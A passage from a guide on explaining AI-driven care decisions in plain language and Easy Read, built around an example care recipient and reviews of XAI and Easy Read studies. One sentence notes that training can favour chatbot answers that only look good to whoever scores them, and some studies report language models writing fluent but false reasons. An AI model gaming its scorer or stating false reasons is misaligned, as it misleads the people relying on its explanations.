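The writer then names each input in the reader's words, so that "co-residence" becomes "you live with a relative". The writer also needs to check how the assessment form defines each input. If the form counts a person as independent when they can dress with reminders, "you can dress without help" will seem false to someone who needs reminding, so the letter should give the form's definition. Labels can also mislead readers about whether an input helped or hurt their case. In the German loan data that Van den Bulck and colleagues used, a "critical" credit history counted in the applicant's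 favour, though it usually sounds like a bad sign.

Numbers work best as counts out of 100. "88% accurate" leaves readers to guess what the model got right 88% of the time. With a count, the writer has to say which cases were counted and what happened in them: "Our staff rechecked 100 decisions. They changed the hours in 12 of them."

The count must come from real results, because a model's score may not be a frequency. One explanation in Van den Bulck and colleagues' study gives a loan applicant a "70% likelihood of credit risk". Rewriting this as "70 out of 100 people like you fail to repay" could overstate the risk, because the researchers trained the model with extra weight on the rarer outcome, which tends to push its scores above the real rate. To get an accurate count, the lender would have to look up what happened to past applicants with similar scores.

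The tool will always calculate 22 hours from the same record, but Ana's record may be wrong, and 22 hours may not be enough. The letter should explain both doubts and tell her what she can do about them.

Quoting the model's confidence score is a poor substitute for a plain-language explanation. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked people to judge loan applications with an AI's help. Participants agreed with two of the AI's wrong recommendations, which had high confidence scores, in 85% and 73% of their decisions. They agreed with three correct recommendations that had low scores in 44% to 71% of decisions. The high-confidence loans may also have looked more clear-cut, so the scores may not explain the whole difference, but participants couldn't rely on them to spot the errors.

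The finished letter might read:

> You will get 22 hours of care a week from 1 March. If you think this is wrong, call Sam Reed on 555 0142 by 28 March. Sam can help you ask for a change.
>
> A computer tool worked out your hours from your record. Two things in your record lowered them:
>
> - Your record says that you can dress without help. If it said that you need help with dressing, the tool would give you 27 hours.
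> - Your record says that you live with a relative. The tool gives fewer hours to people who live with a relative.
>
> Your record also says that you have seizures at night. This raised your hours.
>
> An assessor wrote these things down on 12 January. Please check them. You need help with dressing if someone has to remind you what to put on.
>
> The tool can get people's hours wrong. Last year our staff rechecked 100 decisions. They changed the hours in 12 of them.

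Before sending it, the operator checks each sentence against the tool or the record behind it.

| Sentence in the letter | How to check it |
|---|---|
| "You will get 22 hours" | Compare it with the tool's output and with the hours the care service has booked |
| "the tool would give you 27 hours" | Change that one entry, run the tool again and read off the result |
| "fewer hours to people who live with a relative" | Look up the weight; if the tool isn't linear, test many records or limit the claim to Ana |
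| "This raised your hours" | Remove the entry about seizures and confirm that the hours fall |
| "They changed the hours in 12 of them" | Find the figure in the audit and confirm that staff chose the 100 decisions at random |

Careful people need this step too. For *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) had their own team write 60 explanations from tables of SHAP scores. Seven contained mistakes, or wording too ambiguous for a reader to tell which way an input pushed the prediction or how important it was.

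Some of this procedure is based more on good practice in official writing than on research into AI. Cau and Spano, and Martens and colleagues, ran experiments on AI explanations, but they didn't test whether putting the outcome first or giving counts out of 100 helps readers.

### A plain account of a chatbot

People also need general accounts of how a kind of AI works, and chatbots are the kind they are most likely to use themselves. A bad account can be very easy to read:

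> The chatbot is a computer program trained on a large amount of text from the internet. When you ask a question, it uses patterns from that text to produce an answer. Sometimes the answer contains false information.

A reader could repeat every sentence of this and still trust the chatbot at the wrong moments. If it looks things up, its answers should be as good as its sources, and a hallucination sounds like a rare fault that anyone would notice. A better account describes what happens and ends with something to do:

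> A chatbot is a computer program that writes text. A company trained the program to predict what comes next in a huge amount of text, such as websites, books and computer code. The company then trained it further, using examples of good answers and scores for the program's own answers. When you type a question, the program builds its answer piece by piece. Each piece is a word or part of a word. The program works out which pieces are likely to come next, picks one, and repeats this until the answer is finished. Some chatbots can also search the web. The program learned to write smoothly, so a wrong answer can sound just as sure as a right one. The chatbot may even name a book or a law that does not exist. It is a good idea to check anything important, such as a medicine dose or an appeal deadline, with a person you trust or an official source.

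An explanation should include the second stage of training, because "it predicts the next word" is incomplete without it. This stage changes which words are likely, so that the program tends towards answers that score well. That usually makes the answers more useful, but it can also favour answers that only look good to whoever scores them.

A chatbot can give a fluent answer about a benefits rule but get the date wrong, because its training text contains many examples of how such answers are worded but perhaps only one or two mentions of the rule in Ana's area. Web search reduces this problem but does not remove it, since the chatbot may find an outdated page or summarise a good one badly.

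Comparisons with human thinking are tempting because they are short. Several of them lead to specific mistakes.

| Comparison | Mistake it encourages | Safer wording |
|---|---|---|
| "It looks up the answer in its memory" | Expecting a source behind every statement | "It builds an answer from patterns it learned. If it searched the web, check the pages it found." |
| "It hallucinates" | Expecting errors to be rare and bizarre | "It can give wrong answers that sound right." |
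| "It thinks before it answers" | Treating the steps on the screen as a full record of how it reached the answer | "It writes out steps first. This often helps, but the steps can be wrong too." |
| "It knows you and cares about you" | Relying on it as one would on a friend in a crisis | "It can write in a friendly way, and it may keep notes from earlier chats." |
| "It's just autocomplete" | Assuming that it can only repeat what it has read | "It can work out some problems that it has never seen before." |

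"Hallucinate" has a further drawback for readers who have experienced psychosis, because it names a software error after a symptom of their illness. A leaflet can leave open whether chatbots understand anything in a deeper sense, because readers don't need to know this to decide when to check an answer.

### Scores, examples or counterfactuals?

Ana's letter gives a counterfactual for dressing, but only the direction of the effect for her living situation. The operator could also have explained the decision with attribution scores or similar cases. Each of these ways of wording an explanation has its own typical risk.

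| Wording | What Ana might read | What she might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | "You get 4 hours less for dressing than the average applicant." | A correction would bring her 4 hours |
| Example-based | "Three people with records like yours got 21, 22 and 23 hours." | 22 hours must be right, although the tool picked those people using her wrong entry |
| Counterfactual | "If your record said that you need help with dressing, the tool would give you 27 hours." | Dressing is the only entry that matters |

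Examples have another problem in disability services. If few people in an area share Ana's conditions, she may recognise one of the three.

Cau and Spano compared these approaches in an online experiment with 288 people, most of whom had little experience of loan decisions. Each participant acted as a lender and, after eight practice rounds, accepted or rejected eight applications. One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence and its overall accuracy. The other four groups also saw an explanation: three similar past applications, a bar chart of SHAP scores, an if-then rule, or three altered versions of the application that would have led to a different result. Participants were told the AI was 83% accurate, but it was wrong in three of the eight cases.

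The researchers predicted that the SHAP chart would lead to the most accurate decisions. Neither the result for this prediction (p = 0.035) nor the result for counterfactuals (p = 0.015) met the significance threshold of 0.01, which they had set to allow for several tests.

Counterfactuals looked better in an unplanned follow-up analysis that separated the AI's right recommendations from its wrong ones. Cau and Spano's coefficients suggest that counterfactuals more than doubled the odds of a correct decision when the AI was wrong and made almost no difference when it was right. This is a simpler reading than their own, which is that counterfactuals improved decisions overall but sometimes confused people when the AI was right. The effect would be valuable, since wrong outputs are the ones people most need to catch, but an unplanned analysis can only suggest it.

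Participants rated counterfactuals harder to understand than the SHAP chart. The similar applications had no measurable effect on accuracy, agreement with the AI or effort, even though eleven participants described them as easy or quick to use.

A counterfactual may also be too narrow. A reader told that a house would be worth €50,000 less with 95 square metres of living space doesn't learn what would happen with 90 or 100. An interval counterfactual gives a range instead, such as "between 90 and 100 square metres". Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* with 236 people recruited online. They randomly assigned participants to receive no explanation, SHAP scores, single-point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals, and presented the explanations as sentences, tables or pictures.

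Participants first estimated the prices of 20 houses after seeing the AI's prediction and, except in the control group, an explanation. Those who saw intervals made smaller errors than those who saw no explanation, by about a sixth of a standard deviation. SHAP scores and single-point counterfactuals did not significantly reduce errors. For another 20 houses, participants had to predict the AI's output without seeing it or an explanation. No type of explanation they had seen earlier helped them do this.

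In the last 30 rounds, participants chose between their own estimate and the AI's. The interval group chose the AI's estimate significantly more often than the control group when all ten details of the house were visible, but not when the researchers hid three of them.

Intervals worked better than no explanation, but the explanation types did not differ significantly from one another, so the results don't "clearly show the superiority" of intervals, as Röber and colleagues write. For someone like Ana, it matters more that participants failed to predict the AI's output. They used the explanations to improve the estimate in front of them but didn't learn how the system behaved.

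Participants in both experiments made decisions or estimates. Neither experiment asked them to find a mistake in their own record, and Cau and Spano showed tables and charts where a letter would use sentences. The case for a counterfactual in Ana's letter therefore rests mainly on logic, because a counterfactual answers her question correctly and the score doesn't. Intervals would suit an amount, such as how many hours a week a relative can help, but not a yes-or-no entry such as dressing.

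### When a language model writes the explanation

Thousands of people may need letters like Ana's, and many organisations will want software to write them. The usual method is to calculate SHAP scores or a counterfactual, then have a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, turn the result into prose.

Martens and colleagues call their version XAIstories. To explain a decision based on a table of facts, they give GPT-4 a description of the data, an explanation of SHAP, the model's prediction, and each fact with its SHAP score. They ask GPT-4 for a plausible, fluent story of up to eight sentences that covers the most important facts and ends with a summary. In one of their surveys, lay readers found the stories convincing 93% of the time.

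They also tested comprehension, which is rare in this research. Sixty-eight lay readers answered four questions about credit decisions, once with a SHAP chart and once with a story.

| Task | Correct with story | Correct with chart |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Say how changing two inputs would probably affect the decision | 64.7% | 48.5% |
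| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Make the same credit decision as the model | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The first two differences were statistically significant. The first is large and suggests that prose helps people grasp the main reasons. The second is less clearly a benefit, because readers got credit for inferring the effect of a change from SHAP scores, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this inference is unreliable in general. The last row shows no gain, though Martens and colleagues point out that a reader can understand a decision and still disagree with it.

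The comparison also assumes that the story is true. A sample story in the same paper describes a loan applicant who lives "in their own house", while the table above it lists the applicant's housing as "rent". The researchers showed the first story they got rather than picking the best, so it is a fair sample of what an applicant might have received. An applicant without the table could not tell whether the mistake was in the story, the lender's records or both.

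Language models also change the reasons they are given. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the directions of SHAP scores before giving them to four models, so that, for example, scoring goals counted against a football team's chance of an award. The models should have reported the reversed directions, but they changed between 15% and 31% of them back to the sensible-sounding version. With the genuine scores, the same models got at least 96% of directions right, so a test on unsurprising cases would have missed the problem.

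Real systems contain surprising patterns too. Van den Bulck and colleagues had five language models explain decisions against 400 people about loans, promotions, remedial classes and law school admissions. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, correctly described whether an input counted for or against the person 98.6% of the time. The worst, GPT-4o mini, was correct 71.2% of the time. Most errors were what the researchers call plausible falsehoods. In 86% of the cases where a model got the direction wrong, it presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the decision against them. For example, one to five years of work experience always helped employees, but GPT-4o mini described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases. The same error in Ana's letter would be "your hours are low because you have seizures at night", when the seizures added an hour.

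Some of the false reasons concerned health. The model that predicted students' results did not use their health, and the researchers told the language models this in their instructions. GPT-4o mini still mentioned health to 28% of students whose health was fair or worse, and to 2% of the rest. In nearly half of those mentions, it claimed that health had affected the outcome. A disabled student who received such a letter could appeal against discrimination that had not taken place and leave the real reason unchallenged.

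Van den Bulck and colleagues found that withholding the students' health from the language model almost eliminated these mentions. This would not work for a care tool, where facts about a person's disability are the inputs that the letter has to explain. Withholding health details also did not remove the other plausible falsehoods, which came from ordinary facts such as work experience. The more accurate models largely avoided both problems but were also the most expensive, and a public body buying letters in bulk may be tempted by a cheaper one.

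Software can catch many of these errors. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues used a second language model to read each explanation and list every input with its stated importance, direction and value. A simple program then compared the list with the SHAP table. It flagged all 60 explanations that the researchers had corrupted on purpose and one of the 53 correct ones.

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that both writes explanations and checks them. Its Narrator has GPT-4o write an explanation from the SHAP scores, a note on what the model predicts, and a few sample explanations in the style the organisation wants. Its Grader then uses GPT-4o to score the result for accuracy, completeness and style, and a formula to score its length. If the total is too low, the system can withhold the text and show the usual chart.

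In tests on house prices, student results, poisonous mushrooms and malicious files, every explanation passed the Grader's accuracy check when the Narrator used only the basic prompt. Adding one handwritten sample greatly improved the style, but only about 82% of the explanations then passed for accuracy. Adding samples that the system had generated and the Grader had approved raised this to 95%. An organisation that supplies friendly sample letters to improve the tone may therefore lose accuracy without noticing.

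The Grader also makes mistakes. On 50 explanations that people had already marked, its marks matched theirs 96% of the time, but it passed one of the 16 inaccurate ones. It also failed every explanation in one set of malicious files, probably because they used words such as "larger" and it had no averages to check those words against. No readers took part, so the scores don't show whether anyone understood the explanations. A blind applicant can't use a chart as a fallback, so the system should instead give them fixed sentences that software fills in from the tool's output.

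Fixed sentences may be the better choice from the start when a tool has few inputs. Software could produce Ana's whole letter by rerunning the tool with one entry changed and putting the answer into a sentence that a person has already approved. A language model is worth using when there are too many combinations of facts to write sentences for in advance. Even then, the numbers, dates and counterfactuals should come from the system itself, including when a language model drafts an Easy Read version.

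### Feeling better informed

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested the effect of placing machine-written text beside an XAI chart. They recruited 128 people online in August 2026 and showed them seven scenarios: job prediction from a biography, credit risk, heart attack risk, bike rental demand, risk of death, manufacturing quality, and circuit board defects. The charts included SHAP and LIME plots and heat maps. Every participant saw all seven charts twice, once with an explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol and once without, and the researchers varied which version came first.

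The language model received an image of the chart and some background on the system. The prompt specified six parts for the explanation: what the AI does, what kind of chart it is, how to read it, what it shows in this case, an example or analogy, and what it means in practice. After each chart, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with two statements, one about understanding how the model works and one about trusting its prediction.

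| Average rating | Chart alone | Chart and text | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 | 0.35 |
| Trust in the prediction | 3.76 | 4.01 | 0.26 |

The gain in perceived understanding is equivalent to about one rating in three rising by a point, and the gain in trust to about one in four. Both gains were statistically significant. Perceived understanding rose significantly in all seven scenarios, with gains ranging from 0.19 points for predicting jobs to 0.53 points for circuit-board defects. Trust also rose in all seven, though the increase for predicting jobs was not significant. Explanations of single outputs and of whole systems did about equally well.

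The main result is robust. Truss and colleagues registered the study in advance. Only 75 participants passed every check on attention and honesty, but their results were very similar. An earlier study with 63 other people and an older model, GPT-4o, produced gains of 0.43 and 0.30.

These results don't show that participants understood the charts better, because the researchers asked no questions with right or wrong answers. They acknowledge that the text may have improved people's understanding or merely created an illusion of it. Almost all of the gain in trust accompanied the gain in perceived understanding, which is consistent with either possibility. Participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with the added text, a difference that was not statistically significant. They may have read the text instead of puzzling over the chart, or skimmed it and felt reassured that an explanation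 was there.

The text could also have raised trust by recommending the system. The researchers prompted the language model to include any relevant improvements in accuracy, so participants in the circuit board scenario read that heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. This scenario had the largest gain in perceived understanding and one of the two largest in trust. Readers could rate the system more highly because of the reported accuracy without being able to interpret the heat map. The study didn't test whether people would reject a wrong prediction, so the extra trust may include false trust, meaning acceptance of wrong outputs.

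The participants were also far from typical lay readers. Nearly nine in ten had a bachelor's or master's degree, 95% used AI at least weekly, and 59% reported using XAI tools at least weekly. People who used XAI tools less often gained more on both ratings. This might mean that newcomers benefit most, or equally that they are the easiest to reassure, a possibility Truss and colleagues raise.

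## Making an Easy Read version for people with cognitive disabilities

Suppose Ana has an intellectual disability. To use the plain-language letter, she has to read 17 sentences, remember which of three dates is which, and imagine her record containing different information. Easy Read is for readers who would find this too difficult.

### How Easy Read differs from plain language

Kumar, Glazko and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Readability Metrics*, point out that the international plain language standard treats "easy language" for people with cognitive disabilities as separate. US federal plain language guidelines target a sixth- to eighth-grade reading level (roughly ages 11 to 14), while the Minimum Text Complexity Guidelines, a US standard for simpler texts, call for third grade or below, with common words making up at least 92% of the text.

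Easy Read has no single set of rules. *Easy Read Health Information for People With Intellectual Disabilities* (Wilson, Irvine and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 studies and found 20 different guidance documents among them. Most guidance recommends simple words, short content, a clear layout and supporting pictures. The best-known European rules come from Inclusion Europe, a federation of people with intellectual disabilities and their families. *Bridging the gap in healthcare* (Dam, Heidler and King, 2023) lists some of the main ones: use simple words and short sentences, explain with examples, write numbers as digits and choose a sans-serif font.

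The writer picks out the few things the reader has to know or do and gives each one its own short sentence. The writer removes hard words, except those the reader will meet again, which are explained where they appear. Each idea gets a picture that shows only that idea. The layout stays the same on every page, usually with pictures on the left, large print on the right and plenty of space between the rows, so that the reader can easily tell which picture goes with which words.

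People with intellectual disabilities then review the draft. For an Austrian health website, Dam and colleagues gave printed pages to ten adults with mild to moderate intellectual disabilities, who had two to three weeks to read them. Care staff noted their comments on both the first draft and the revised one. Ten other adults tried the website. The long reading period matters because someone who reads slowly may have little to say in a one-hour meeting.

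Practice is often weaker than this. Of the 24 studies in which Wilson and colleagues found some form of quality check, 13 included people with intellectual disabilities in the writing or reviewing, and only three involved them from start to finish. Managers often gave the final approval. Wilson and colleagues found no evidence that involving disabled people improves the text, but they argue that involving them is right anyway.

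Reviewers should check tone as well as difficulty. *Easy read health information for people with intellectual disabilities* (Buell, Pounds et al., 2024) compared five Easy Read texts with the standard versions and found that the language in the Easy Read versions was often less empowering and inclusive. An operator could easily do the same in a text for Ana by changing "you can ask for a change" to "you must tell us".

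Šveřepa, Inclusion Europe's chief executive, and El Amrani, one of its editors, who has an intellectual disability, describe common abuses of Easy Read in *We want to understand the world we live in*. Some texts look like Easy Read because the lines are short but follow hardly any of the rules. Others mention that a document exists but leave out its contents. Some arrive after the original, when part of the time for responding has already gone. If Ana's Easy Read letter comes two weeks late, her deadline should be extended by two weeks.

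### Turning Ana's letter into Easy Read

The operator's Easy Read version might look like this, with each row of the table as one block on the page.

| Picture | Words |
|---|---|
| A care worker at a front door, with the number 22 | You will get **22 hours** of care each week. |
| A calendar showing 1 March | This starts on **1 March**. |
| A photo of Sam, with a phone | Do you think this is wrong? Call **Sam Reed** on **555 0142**. Sam can help you. |
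| A calendar showing 28 March | The last day to call Sam is **28 March**. |
| A computer | A computer worked out your hours. The computer can get hours wrong. |
| A sheet of paper with Ana's name on it | The computer used your **record**. Your record is what we wrote down about you. |
| A photo of the assessor | This person came to see you in January. They wrote your record. |
| A woman pulling on a jumper alone | Your record says that you can get dressed **on your own**. |
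| Someone handing the woman her jumper | Do you need help to get dressed? Do you need someone to remind you what to put on? Then your record is **wrong**. |
| The number 27 | If we correct this, the computer will give you **27 hours**. |
| Two people at a kitchen table | Your record says that you live with someone in your family. You get fewer hours because of this. |
| A bed and a moon | Your record says that you have seizures at night. You get more hours because of this. |

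This version has about as many words as the plain letter but spreads them over several pages. Most of the changes put the same information in an easier form, and only a few remove information.

The biggest cut is the audit result, that staff changed the hours in 12 of 100 decisions. To use it, Ana would have to think about a group of strangers and then apply the proportion to herself. "The computer can get hours wrong" is enough to make her check, though it leaves out how often mistakes happen. The Easy Read version also omits the date of the assessment, which would distract from the two dates she needs. A photo of the assessor will probably remind her of the visit better than "12 January" would.

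The longest sentence in the plain letter required her to imagine a different record: "If it said that you need help with dressing, the tool would give you 27 hours." The Easy Read version has a question about her real life, followed by an explanation of what her answer means. It still needs one "if", because without it the letter would read as a promise of 27 hours before anyone had agreed to correct the record.

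The Easy Read version replaces "tool" with "computer", "assessor" with "this person" and "relative" with "someone in your family". It also changes "without help" to "on your own", because most guidelines advise against negatives. It keeps "record" and defines it, because Sam will use the word on the phone.

Keeping only the fact about dressing would cut the reasons from three to one, but the operator doesn't know which entry is wrong. If Ana has moved out of the family home, the shorter letter would leave out the entry she needs to correct.

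Two safeguards make the remaining cuts less risky. First, the plain letter goes in the same envelope, so that Ana or anyone helping her can find what the Easy Read version leaves out. One organisation that Kumar and colleagues studied similarly prints the original text under its simplified version. Second, because reviewers can't read every applicant's private letter, the operator should have them review a sample letter for an invented person, along with every sentence and picture that the software might insert.

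### When someone should read it with her

Many people who use Easy Read don't read it alone. In 16 of the studies that Wilson and colleagues reviewed, people with intellectual disabilities valued having a supporter, and in three they said the text was not enough without someone to talk it through. A supporter can explain a word, give an example from the reader's own life, or show what the text describes. With Ana, a supporter might ask what happened when she got dressed this morning.

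Supporters can also slant or leave out information. Chinn and Homeyard (2016), in *Easy read and accessible information for people with intellectual disabilities*, describe studies in which supporters used health leaflets to press for approved behaviour instead of explaining the choices, or avoided parts they found upsetting. Ana's relative might feel accused by the line about living with family, or might prefer not to reopen the question of who helps her dress.

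The operator should therefore offer a supporter whenever it writes to someone to cut their care or set a deadline, and let that person choose the supporter. Staff who made the decision are a poor choice, because they have a reason to want it accepted. The supporter should talk directly to Ana, and she should keep a copy of the letter to look at by herself. If she can't read at all, posting her an Easy Read letter would satisfy a policy but she would learn nothing from it, so somebody has to go through it with her or give her a recording.

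### Dementia, aphasia, autism and dyslexia

Easy Read was developed for people with intellectual disabilities, and research on it has focused on them too. Wilson and colleagues excluded people with dyslexia and anyone whose cognitive impairment began in adulthood, which rules out most people with dementia or aphasia. The changes below are based on what each condition makes difficult and on ordinary good practice, and trials of Easy Read don't directly support them.

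| Condition | What may be hard | What to change in Ana's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Dementia | Remembering the letter, the visit or the deadline | Put the outcome, Sam's number and the last day on one page, and phone her again before 28 March |
| Aphasia | Finding and understanding words, sometimes including numbers | Keep the content, make key words stand out, and offer a meeting where she can point, draw or tick an answer |
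| Autism | Vague wording and not knowing what will happen next; many autistic people read complex text easily | Offer the full letter, define "help" exactly, describe what Sam will ask, and let her reply in writing |
| Dyslexia | Turning print into words, not the ideas themselves | Keep the plain letter, with clear spacing and an audio version |

The same letter may not work for all these readers. A person with dementia may answer the question about dressing from memories of ten years ago, so the operator should also ask someone who is there in the mornings. A person with aphasia may know that the record is wrong but be unable to explain it on the phone, so having to call Sam is a barrier. Most people with dyslexia don't need the cuts, which remove information they could have used. An autistic person may also have an intellectual disability, and someone with dementia may have had dyslexia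 all their life, so the operator should ask people which version they want rather than assign one by diagnosis.

### A roadmap for explanations that adapt

Software could in principle make these choices for each reader. *Explainable AI for all* (Tielman, Suárez-Figueroa and colleagues, 2024) sets out a research roadmap for doing this for people with cognitive disabilities. The paper is conceptual and is built around three questions: how much a person needs to understand, what explanation suits that person, and how the AI system can produce it.

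Tielman and colleagues argue that how explainable a system should be depends on its impact, so a song recommender needs to explain less than a system that recommends medical treatment. They say it also depends on responsibility, and here they use the idea of meaningful human control, which came out of debates about autonomous weapons. Under this idea, the system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people involved, and it must be possible to trace what it does back to at least one person who properly understands the moral significance of its actions. A user who can't take on that responsibility alone may share it with family or professionals, who then need explanations of their own.

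They illustrate this with John, an imagined man of 50 whose intellectual disability affects his short-term memory. His healthy-eating app gives better advice the more personal data it collects, and he finds it hard to weigh privacy against performance. The app produces separate explanations for him, his family and his doctors. It flags the parts that are difficult to explain, so that John knows when to ask for help, and later reminds him what they decided together.

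The second question is what level of understanding a user can reach, and which explanation would help them reach it. Tielman and colleagues expect personalisation to matter more than simplification, because a text that suits one reader may not suit another. They also warn that simplifying a text can make it slightly false. In their other scenario, a museum guide app talks to Mary, a student with a reading disability. Whenever it detects a possible inaccuracy in its easy version, it tells her and offers the original. Ana's Easy Read letter could include a similar note: "We left some things out. They are in the other letter."

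The third question, how a system could generate the explanation, is the hardest technically. Most methods produce scores for inputs, but people who want to act need to know what would change the result. Tielman and colleagues point to FACE, a method that looks for counterfactuals a person could realistically reach. It searches for a route to the other outcome through real, similar cases, because the smallest change that flips an output may describe a combination of facts that hardly anyone has. Its developers demonstrated it on images of handwritten digits but had not tested it with users in a real application. It would also suit John better than Ana, who needs to correct a record rather than change her circumstances.

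In the roadmap's next steps, developers find out what an explanation must adapt to, adapt it, and evaluate the result with the people concerned. For the evaluation, Tielman and colleagues suggest that systems could also check their own success by measuring text complexity or engagement. This is a weak test, because a reader can be engaged by a simple text and still misunderstand it.

The vaulting comparison also doesn't cover people who can't reach the required level of understanding with any form of explanation. An operator might accept less understanding, which would be fine for a song recommender. But for a cut in care, the operator should change the procedure, for example by having a person check the record with Ana before the cut takes effect.

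### Does Easy Read help people understand?

People who use Easy Read tend to like it. For *How do Australian mental health services use easy read* (2023), Newman, Fisher and Trollor interviewed 49 people at two mainstream mental health services, one specialist service and a disability advocacy organisation in New South Wales. Everyone who used Easy Read said it helped understanding. Most used it with support, as words and pictures to share in a conversation, although four people with intellectual disabilities also valued being able to read by themselves.

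Most staff in the mainstream services did not use Easy Read. On inpatient wards, staff mainly used it to tell patients about routines, and they noticed less distress and more compliance. Compliance is a doubtful measure of how well an explanation works, since a patient who understands a treatment better may refuse it. Newman and colleagues could not interview any patients with intellectual disabilities from the mental health services. The participants with intellectual disabilities came through the advocacy organisation. The researchers had sought out people who used or made Easy Read, so participants were likely to favour it.

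The evidence for adapted information is much weaker when researchers ask questions with right and wrong answers. Chinn and Homeyard reviewed 42 papers on adapted information, mostly about health. Seven compared how well people understood adapted and unadapted versions, and only one found that people understood the adapted version better. That study added symbols to the text, but another study of symbols found no benefit. People with stronger reading or cognitive skills generally understood more, and adapting the text tended not to help those who struggled. Practitioners' reports on their own leaflets were overwhelmingly positive, but Chinn and Homeyard note that busy staff are unlikely to write up a leaflet that failed.

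*An open randomised controlled trial of the effects of linguistic simplification* (Buell, Langdon and colleagues, 2019) is the most careful test of Easy Read wording. The researchers wrote two texts of about 280 words on food and health, with matching layouts and, as far as possible, the same pictures. They modelled one on the simplest Easy Read documents from England's Department of Health, at a US fourth-grade level, and the other on the hardest, at university level. Sixty adults with intellectual disabilities each read one text, either alone or with mediation. In mediation, the researcher followed a script to summarise the text, clarify each page, ask an example question and make a prediction. Everyone then answered eight questions, starting with simple recall and ending with problems such as what someone with a broken arm should eat.

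Neither simpler wording nor mediation made a significant difference. The only significant difference between any two groups appeared once the researchers allowed for vocabulary, when people who had the simple text with mediation scored higher than those who had the complex text with mediation. No such pattern appeared when they allowed for reading ability instead. Vocabulary alone accounted for about 47% of the variation in scores.

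Easy Read may still work despite this result. Both texts had the pictures and layout of Easy Read, so the trial compared two levels of wording rather than Easy Read with an ordinary leaflet. Even the simple text was too hard for many participants, whose average reading age was about seven. The researchers had also planned the trial to detect a very large effect. With about 15 people in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate one, and the results are compatible with simpler wording changing scores by as much as four points out of 28. The mediation followed a script and participants were mostly passive, unlike in a conversation where a supporter asks Ana about her morning.

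Research on individual text features also casts doubt on some of the guidelines. Buell and colleagues summarise experiments by Fajardo and colleagues with readers who have intellectual disabilities. How well these readers drew inferences depended on which linking words the text used, such as "and", "because", "so" and "but", and on how familiar those words were. Using more common words made no significant difference. In another study, readers scored lower on texts that repeated nouns and verbs more often, although British government guidance recommends repetition over variety.

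This is a reason to keep "because" in Ana's letter. If a writer shortens "You get fewer hours because of this" to "You get fewer hours", Ana has to work out the connection herself. The finding on repetition is harder to apply. Several sentences in the letter start with "Your record says", and only a test with readers could show whether this repetition helps or tires them.

Ten years after Chinn and Homeyard, Wilson and colleagues reached much the same conclusion. The studies they found were small, with a median of seven participants with intellectual disabilities, and none showed that the Easy Read text itself significantly improved knowledge. One randomised study reported better knowledge that lasted for six months, but supporters were present throughout, so it is unclear whether the text or the supporters caused the improvement. In a smaller study, people generally scored higher with verbal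 support, but it lowered scores in 17% of cases.

Almost all of this research concerns health or other public information. Neither review set out to cover AI, and Tielman and colleagues reported in 2024 that real-world studies of XAI for people with cognitive disabilities were lacking. *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* (2026) comes closer, with two randomised experiments that used a language model to simplify explanations of treatment apps for insomnia and nicotine dependence. But the participants came from a general online panel, and the researchers asked only how well people felt they understood.

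An AI decision may well be harder to explain than a diet. A leaflet on food mostly states facts, but Ana has to connect an entry in her record to a number of hours and then see that correcting the entry would change the hours. The operator has good reason to offer Easy Read, because people ask for it and may be unable to use anything else, but it has no grounds to assume that a person who received the Easy Read version understood it.

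### What a reading grade leaves out

Organisations often check Easy Read with a readability formula. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, which Buell and colleagues used for their two texts, estimates the US school grade that a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The formula measures only length. "You get fewer hours because of this" and "You get extra hours because of this" have the same score, although one of them is false. The formula also doesn't account for definitions or pictures beside words. Researchers developed such formulas for readers without disabilities.

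A high grade-level score can still be a useful sign that a text is too hard. Wilson and colleagues cite two analyses in which health texts labelled Easy Read had an average reading age of 13 to 14, although research suggests that about eight would suit the readers. A low score is much weaker evidence that readers will understand the text. *The Readability Study*, a randomised trial in Australia, found no difference in people's knowledge when only the grade level of health information changed. In a trial with 211 people who produce health information, Ayre (2024) found that an automated editing tool helped them write at a lower grade level. Together, these results suggest that software can lower the score without necessarily improving readers' knowledge.

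Wider rewriting can help the general public. *Simplifying informed consent as a universal precaution* (Feinberg, Gajra and colleagues, 2024) tested 192 adults in Georgia and found that participants scored significantly better on a consent form with simpler grammar and vocabulary. The contrast with Buell and colleagues' trial suggests that what works for most lay readers may not work for people with intellectual disabilities.

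Kumar and colleagues held focus groups with 11 practitioners at three US disability organisations that write for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities. They also used 28 measures to compare 33 documents with the simplified versions that four organisations had made. The average reading grade level fell from 14.7 to 10.2, while published targets range from 3 to 8. Only ten of the simplified documents reached grade 8 or below, and only one reached grade 6.

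The practitioners nevertheless said that the documents served their communities well. They cared more about accuracy, complete lists, definitions and context than about the score. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the guidelines may miss things that matter to readers. It is also possible that the documents are too hard and that the people who gave up on them never sent feedback. The study can't settle this because, as the researchers acknowledge, they did not test the documents with readers.

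Legal terms don't fully explain the high scores either. Kumar and colleagues attribute one organisation's average of grade 11.1 to the terms it needed to summarise bills accurately. But its summaries also average 21.3 words per sentence, with 1.56 syllables per word. If the sentences averaged 13.3 words, like those of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another organisation in the sample, the same vocabulary would score about grade 8.0. The sentences may also be shorter than the analysis recorded. It found no headings in any organisation's documents and an average paragraph length of 625 words in one set, which suggests that the software lost the layout and may have run bullet points together. A writer who gets a bad score should check what the program counted before changing any words.

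### Should AI write the Easy Read version?

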